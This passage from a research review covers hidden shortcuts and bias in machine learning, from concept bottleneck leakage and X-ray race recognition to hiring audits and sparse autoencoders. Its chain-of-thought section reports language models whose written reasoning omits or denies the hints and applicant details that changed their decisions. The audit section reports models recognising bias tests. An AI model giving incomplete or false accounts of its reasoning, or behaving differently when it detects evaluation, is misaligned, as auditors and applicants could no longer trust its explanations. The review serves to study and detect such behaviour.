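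Leakage can occur even if the first network never sees the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset with no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these scores. Both true concept labels were "no" for every picture, so predictions based on them could be no more than 50% accurate, but the second network reached 69%. The "is a 4" score reflects how closely a picture resembles a 4, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 2.

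A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two facts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time; otherwise, the answer depends on the third. A model using only the two true concepts could therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also partly encoded the missing fact, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75.

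Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't make the answers less accurate, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it by the accuracy that the true concepts can't explain:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

Other leakage measures compare how much information the concept scores carry about the answer with how much the true concepts carry. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied one of these measures to four types of concept model. One type scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from the concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's answer depends on the concepts.

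### Attempts to stop leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information if there are enough of them. For example, ten such concepts can sort pictures into 1,024 groups.

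*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a score for revealing its concept but doesn't penalise it for revealing anything else. The paper adds a penalty for this extra information. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the score and a target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two spurs with scores of 2.5 and 3.5 would both move towards 3, which shrinks the difference that could have identified the hospital.

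Stopping leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) trained bird models with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model that also had 500 unlabelled numbers to use as needed reached 73.3%. The second model's training included an extra term that rewarded correct answers when all the concept scores were replaced with their true values, so it still responded well to corrections. For each species, its five largest weights were mostly on the same concepts as in the model without leakage.

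Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and that practical models need it. This argument is good when applied to models that people can correct, but weaker for models that people read to find bad patterns, because the 500 unnamed numbers could encode a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but considers them a general problem of neural networks.

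Correcting only some of a model's concept scores can even make its answers worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out that a busy user will correct only a few concepts, and the rest of the model may have learned to compensate for a wrong score. They trained bird models with 50 concepts and Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point exceeded the error with no corrections. Penalising such increases during training lowered the figure to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%, and the increases that remained were very small.

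### Networks that compare patches with examples

Prototype networks need no list of concepts. They justify an answer by showing that part of the new picture resembles part of a training picture. The best-known version is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018), which Rudin co-authored. It turns each region of a picture into a vector z and compares it with learned vectors called prototypes, several for each class. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity between a region and a prototype p as

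similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and calculates the answer from these numbers. At the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest patch from a real training picture of the same class, so that users can look at it.

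On ordinary photographs, the matches usually make sense. *This Looks Like That* reports, for example, that the patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. But the network measures distance between vectors, and two patches with similar vectors can look different to a person.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed this by changing the pixels in part of a bird photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. The network still identified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with very high similarity.

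That experiment required deliberate tampering, but their second used a flaw that could easily arise when pictures come from several sources. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which people can barely distinguish from the originals. The network then found strong matches in compressed test pictures of those species, but much weaker ones in uncompressed versions of the same pictures. Its accuracy also dropped on the uncompressed versions, so it had learned to use the compression.

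A user of this network would see two matching bird heads and have no reason to object. The explanation correctly shows which patches the network compared, but does not show that they matched partly because of compression. Varying the training pictures made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where users are less likely to recognise a strange match than with birds.

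### Race recognition in medical images

Concepts and prototypes help only if people can name, or at least see, what a network uses. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a case where people apparently can do neither. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99. It stayed above 0.95 when they tested each network on the two collections it wasn't trained on.

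They then checked whether obvious differences between the groups could explain this.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |

None of the first three comes close to the images. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well.

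The cue had no clear location either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided the X-rays into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A single square from the top or middle row was enough for an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88. Networks also performed well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, even though radiologists could no longer recognise these images as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible.

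A list of medical concepts would not include such a pattern, but the concept scores could still leak it. Readable inputs don't solve the problem either. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Each measurement has a familiar name, but a reader couldn't tell from the names that the values together reveal race.

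Later studies have identified some of the cues. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a program that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It applies the program to images that a network had confidently classified as showing White or Asian patients, and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from heart ultrasound videos was less accurate and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. The chest X-ray cue may therefore be a mixture of many weak signals, some of which people could name once they found them.

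As with the hospital cue, a network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that networks trained only to detect disease had learned features that also predict race. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes earlier work in which such networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnosis relied on it little or not at all. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure new disparities, but they doubted that developers could remove information about race and recommended auditing results by race, sex and age. *Drop the shortcuts*, however, reported that altering the training images made race harder to detect and diagnosis fairer.

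As with the health-care cost score, an audit by race depends on choosing the right measure. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models. On data from one hospital, no model showed a significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 showed one in the false positive rate. This is possible because a group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients within that group. Adding 0.1 to every score in one group leaves its AUC unchanged but puts more of its healthy members above a cut-off that all groups share. When the study compared patients of similar age from the same hospital with the same X-ray view, 88 models still showed a significant difference in false positives.

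## Hidden bias in hiring tools and language models

Radiologists cannot see a patient's race in a chest X-ray, so they were unlikely to notice that a network had learned to recognise it. Bad patterns in hiring software can also be hard to spot, even though anyone can read a résumé. Many ordinary words carry some information about who wrote them, and language models can use that information without mentioning it in their output.

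### Amazon's résumé tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story, relies on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Amazon set up a team in 2014 to automate the search for good candidates. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and places and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

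The models had learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men. They lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, but favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

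Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but according to Dastin's sources, this did not rule out discrimination in other ways. For example, the models could still favor men through verbs that men use more often. Suppose "executed" adds 0.1 stars, and 40% of men but only 10% of women use it. Men then gain 0.03 stars more than women on average, which hardly anyone reading the weights would notice. Twenty such verbs would create a gap of 0.6 stars, even though no single weight looks objectionable.

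Later studies confirm that résumés can reveal demographic information even after the obvious words are deleted. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for men and women. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 résumés with identical lists of languages and found that the prose alone revealed demographic information, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757.

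Much about the Amazon case is not public. The story omits the type of model the team used, the outcome it predicted, the size of the penalties and how the team discovered them. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations, so it is unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Amazon abandoned the tool both because it was biased and because it often recommended unqualified people, with results that were almost random. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

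### Dialect and covert stereotypes

Employers now use large language models to screen applicants. Developers usually train these models with human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. As a result, a model tends to reject a stereotype when asked about it, but that answer does not show how the model will treat an applicant.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people judge speakers of different dialects. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the model's probabilities for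 adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The paired texts mean the same thing and the prompts never mention race, so any difference must come from the dialect. Results were similar for tweets with unmatched meanings.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated speakers of African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

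Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which, unlike GPT-3, was trained with human feedback. Crowd workers had rated how favourable each adjective was, from −2 to 2.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The model's direct statements became much more positive, while its associations with the dialect barely changed. A developer who tested only direct statements would have concluded that the training had worked. Larger models also showed less prejudice in direct statements but more prejudice against the dialect.

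The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of the dialect in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. No employer or court would decide based on one tweet, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. The researchers tested whether a bias against all dialects or all non-standard grammar explained the results, and found that neither did. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, from 2023.

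### An association test for language models

The word embedding association test needs access to a model's vectors, which many companies keep private. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, devised a version that needs only the model's answers. A prompt gives the model two names or groups and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the two next to each word. For a test of gender and science, the score is

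bias = share of girls' words that are humanities + share of boys' words that are sciences − 1

The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for a perfectly stereotyped one. In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" seven, five of them sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it put "white" next to all eight positive words and "black" next to all eight negative ones, which scores 1.

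Across eight models, including GPT-4, Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. Yet GPT-4 had correctly chosen "not enough info" 98% of the time on an existing test with questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. A journal version of the study appeared in 2025.

The way a model sorts words is weak evidence of prejudice. "Black" and "white" have meanings unrelated to race, and a model that sorts school subjects by gender may only be reproducing an association it was asked to guess. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave the models decisions to make. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. The model had to choose between them, but an unbiased model would have recommended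 each for the executive job about half the time. The decisions were less biased than the word lists. Comparing two people may bring out preferences that do not appear when a model assesses applicants one at a time, as many screening tools do.

### How realistic details brought bias back

Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated race and gender bias when models assessed résumés. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

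The instructions worked with simple prompts. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts. With these details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

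Removing the diversity statements that came from Meta's careers page made little difference, although they had seemed a likely cause. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore cannot assume that a prompt that passed one test will still work after someone adds a paragraph about the company.

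Removing names would not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal things besides race, but college names are the same kind of clue here as the women's colleges were in Amazon's data.

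### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal calculations instead of their instructions. As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every word or word fragment as a vector. The researchers ran the models on invented decision scenarios that differed only in the person's race or gender, and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies, gave a direction u. The edit moves every vector v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

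new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u has length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose the averages along the race direction are 4 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so b = 3. The edit changes a value of 4.2 or 1.9 along that direction to 3 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Hard debiasing of word embeddings would have set both values to zero, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. In early trials, setting the values to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

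The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every position in the text, in four models with public weights. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college clues, although the directions came from scenarios that stated or implied race in other ways. In settings without bias, the overall share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit reduced general ability more in some models than in others. On a broad knowledge test, Mistral Small's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8%, while the smaller Gemma-3 model's score fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

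Like linear erasure in word embeddings, this edit probably leaves traces of race and gender that a more complex classifier could find. But the evidence for it is better than the early evidence for hard debiasing, because Karvonen and Marks measured its effect on decisions. The edit also required little understanding of how the model reached those decisions. The researchers needed examples labelled by race and gender, but not the readable features that sparse autoencoders try to extract. Because the edit relies on these labels, it can't help with a bias that nobody has thought to label.

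### Whether written reasoning counts as transparency

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, not a description of its internal calculations, though it can look like a convenient form of transparency because a recruiter can read it without technical training. Unlike most post hoc explanations, it is written before the answer, and the model can use it to reach that answer.

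Turpin and colleagues provided the standard early evidence against relying on a model's written reasoning in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the added text. Later work found that newer reasoning models sometimes denied seeing a hint that had influenced them.

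Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring, without planting a hint. In settings where three models made biased decisions, they searched the models' explanations by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found no references to race or gender. They also examined the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which in one setting selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, but they found no acknowledgment of this in the reasoning.

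*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for such omissions. One language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might affect a decision. For each detail, the program writes two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without, and checks whether the tested model accepts one version significantly more often. It reports such a difference as a hidden bias if the model's reasoning cites the detail in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

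In hiring, the program found hidden preferences for women in five of seven models and for Black-sounding names, also in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points. It also found preferences nobody had been looking for. One model preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description mentioned no languages, and three gave loans more readily to applicants with better English. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, the program detected 85% of the planted biases. The program can only test details the first model generates, and a detail it finds may be a legitimate reason that the tested model did not mention.

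One of their loan examples shows why reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect bias. Two applications were identical except for a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared. Most explanations may even be accurate, because if a name changes 5 decisions in 100, the other 95 explanations can correctly omit it.

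Researchers disagree about how much an omission from a model's stated reasoning proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. That may be enough for checking a calculation, but not for a discrimination case, where the omitted influence is the one that matters.

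Models also differ in what their responses reveal. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related detail in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. Grok's responses sometimes listed diversity as a reason to admit a student, which a reader could notice and challenge. In loan decisions, its responses mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant. A reader can check that claim only by changing the background and running the model again. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a bias, but the absence of any mention of bias isn't evidence that the model is unbiased.

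### Hiring audits of current models

Most audits send a model pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. It made the same decision about both candidates in 94% of pairs. These are four of the results:

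| Model | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12, favours white names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80, favours women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white or male names. For comparison, a field experiment with 108 large US companies found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues stress that a preference for Black or female candidates is also unequal treatment.

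Two audits of more recent models found little or no bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models by varying names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian caste. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical priority to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 points.

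Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models recognised the audit. The models always ranked candidates with identical qualifications equal when they appeared side by side, and later described 89% of these requests as tests of bias. Recognising the test could explain the equal rankings, but the models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models called the request a test of bias in only 2% of answers and still showed no significant bias. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking at least as much as any demographic difference.

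This is good evidence about names in short prompts, but Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, so current models might not stay unbiased when given the company descriptions that Karvonen and Marks used. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that job postings with assertive wording lowered six models' scores for female candidates, mainly when the prompt explicitly stated the candidate's gender or race.

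An audit that tests only for race and gender bias can also miss age bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants, and the penalty for older applicants ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. Bone and colleagues also tested each model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models, and the average drop across all ten was 3.6 points.

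Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training also explains the shift towards Black and female candidates. Bone and colleagues' evidence is less clear, because the change for race almost disappeared when they left out two unusual models. They found that post-training made the models better at choosing qualified applicants but also made their choices more alike. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, it was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones.

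Some biases may form only once a model is in use. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which language models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned whether each choice had succeeded. All the groups were equally likely to succeed, but the models developed stereotypes about them, more readily than people had in the same game. Because these stereotypes formed during the game, searching the training data could not have found them.

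Experiments with invented applicants cannot show how real applicants fare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues) analysed 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates were for positions where the algorithm's results met the US legal standard for adverse impact on their group. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the vendor's platform as pymetrics.

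Earlier studies had found little adverse impact because they combined all the vendor's data. Suppose one employer's algorithm passes 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, and another's does the reverse. If each group sends equal numbers of applications to the two employers, the combined pass rate is 50% for both groups. In the study of AI-written résumés that Bot Mutiny describes, the average gender gap in screening was also close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Few outsiders can make such detailed comparisons with real applications. Bommasani and colleagues say theirs is the only independent group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms on this scale, and they suggest that governments may need to require access to the data.

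## Finding and removing gender features inside language models

Karvonen and Marks needed examples labelled by race and gender before they could edit their hiring models. Other researchers try to break a network's activity into parts that people can understand. A person can then inspect the parts and remove any that shouldn't influence the answer, without having to identify the problem in advance. The best-known test of this approach used biographies of professors and nurses.

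### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in a language model's vectors is a neuron, and most neurons respond to an odd mixture of things rather than to a single concept such as gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe one such neuron in Pythia-70M, a small public language model. It responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly to anything containing capital letters or numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession.

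One possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by letting the properties share them. Two neurons can hold three properties like this:

| Property of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| University | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For a text about a woman in medicine, the first two rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Every combination of properties gives a different pair of numbers, except that having all three gives the same pair as having none. The network therefore loses little if all three rarely occur together. But a person who looks only at neuron 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about medicine or universities.

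### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that rewrites these vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction v of length 1. For a vector x, the autoencoder calculates a strength f for every feature, most of them zero, so that

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the dictionary and the calculation of the strengths to minimise

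distance between x and its reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1. In the example above, reconstructing the text about a woman in medicine uses the "woman" and "medicine" features at a strength of 1 each, which gives a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A single "woman in medicine" feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would reconstruct the vector just as well with a penalty of only 0.1. An autoencoder may therefore merge two properties that nearly always occur together, so the training text should also include cases where they occur apart. Marks and colleagues used The Pile, a large collection of general text.

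Their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the vectors had numbers. In the vectors that one layer passes to the next, about 50 to 110 features were active at a time. Nobody chooses the features' meanings in advance, so a person has to infer them from the texts in which each feature is active. Human raters scored how interpretable features and neurons were from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 33 and randomly chosen features 53, while the features that mattered most in the experiment with professors and nurses averaged 82. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

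### Professors, nurses and 55 deleted features

The biographies came from *Bias in Bios* (2019), a dataset of about 400,000 short texts, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. According to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which uses the same texts to control bias in an image generator, the biographies come from an archive of web pages and the gender labels from the pronouns.

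Marks and colleagues tested the hardest version of the problem, using a training set that contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly, so the labels gave no way to tell whether the classifier should learn gender or profession. They trained a linear classifier on vectors from Pythia-70M and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

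To find out what the classifier relied on, they estimated how much setting each feature's strength to zero would change its error. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they used gradients. If the error changes by 0.3 for each unit of a feature's strength, and that strength is 2, removing the feature changes the error by about 0.6. Because the gradient can vary between the actual strength and zero, they measured it at ten points in that range.

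This left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In total, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

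| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Sees only similarity to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed by hand, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
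| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On the balanced set, the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender match gender 50% of the time. Removing the gender features by hand brought the classifier close to 50%, and retraining it on the original, misleading data made it perform almost as well as one trained on balanced data. This worked better than the linear erasure experiment by Belrose and colleagues, where refitting the classifier undid about two thirds of the improvement.

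Marks and colleagues couldn't choose neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they had a program choose the 55 neurons using labels from the balanced set. The result was still much worse than with the hand-picked features, which were chosen without those labels.

All four steps of the transparency argument succeeded here, but the conditions made noticing and judging easy. The people who inspected the features had designed the experiment, so they knew gender was the unwanted signal. Gender is also a familiar idea, and many of the features just detected pronouns or names. A real developer might face a cue as obscure as the hospital markings in X-rays.

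Gender and profession also rarely coincide so completely. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested a different remedy on the same biographies. Job-related words predicted profession so well that the researchers had to flip a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue.

### Automating the search

Reviewing features by hand is slow, so *SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automatic test of autoencoders. A program selects the features most associated with the unwanted signal, removes them, and measures how much the classifier improves. A good autoencoder should score well because it keeps gender and profession in separate features.

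Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found this score unreliable. When the program removed 500 features, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. When it removed many features in tests on artificial data with known features, the score fell as the autoencoder's true quality rose. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. This criticism applies to the automatic score and provides little evidence about the original experiment, in which people chose the features.

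*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to find influential features. The method records the features' strengths once, then fits a regression that predicts the classifier's answer from them. A penalty on the size of the weights leaves only a few features in the formula. On the biographies, this gave comparable accuracy with much less computation. But the method relies only on which features vary together and doesn't test the effect of changing one, so the regression could select a feature that accompanies the one the classifier uses. Yin and colleagues describe their results as a map of dependencies and don't claim to measure the effect of each connection.

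### Missing, split and mislabelled features

A person can remove a gender feature only if the dictionary contains it. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's vectors. Deleting this missed part from the vectors that pass between layers severely disrupted the model on a grammar task.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct data well while missing most of the features that produced it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

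Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders in which they fixed either the features' directions or their activity patterns at random values.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Features can therefore look meaningful even when training has done little to find them. Marks and colleagues have stronger evidence than how their features look, because removing the features changed the classifier as intended. But they compared the features only with neurons, not with those from a partly random dictionary, which might have worked nearly as well.

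A dictionary can also divide a concept differently from how a person would. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. They also concluded that recognising politicians, a separate task, took eight features. Gender could be divided in the same way, so removing a feature chosen from English examples alone might leave the bias intact in other languages.

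Feature descriptions can also be wrong. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to read, so researchers often ask a language model to describe them. One feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who relied on that description would keep or remove the feature for the wrong reason.

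### Simple probes and the replies to them

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a network's vectors. Kantamneni and colleagues used probes to test whether sparse autoencoders have practical value. If an autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad data. They assembled 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained probes on two language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Some probes used autoencoder features and others used the original vectors.

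In ordinary conditions, features gave the best result on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no overall advantage when data was scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression did better.

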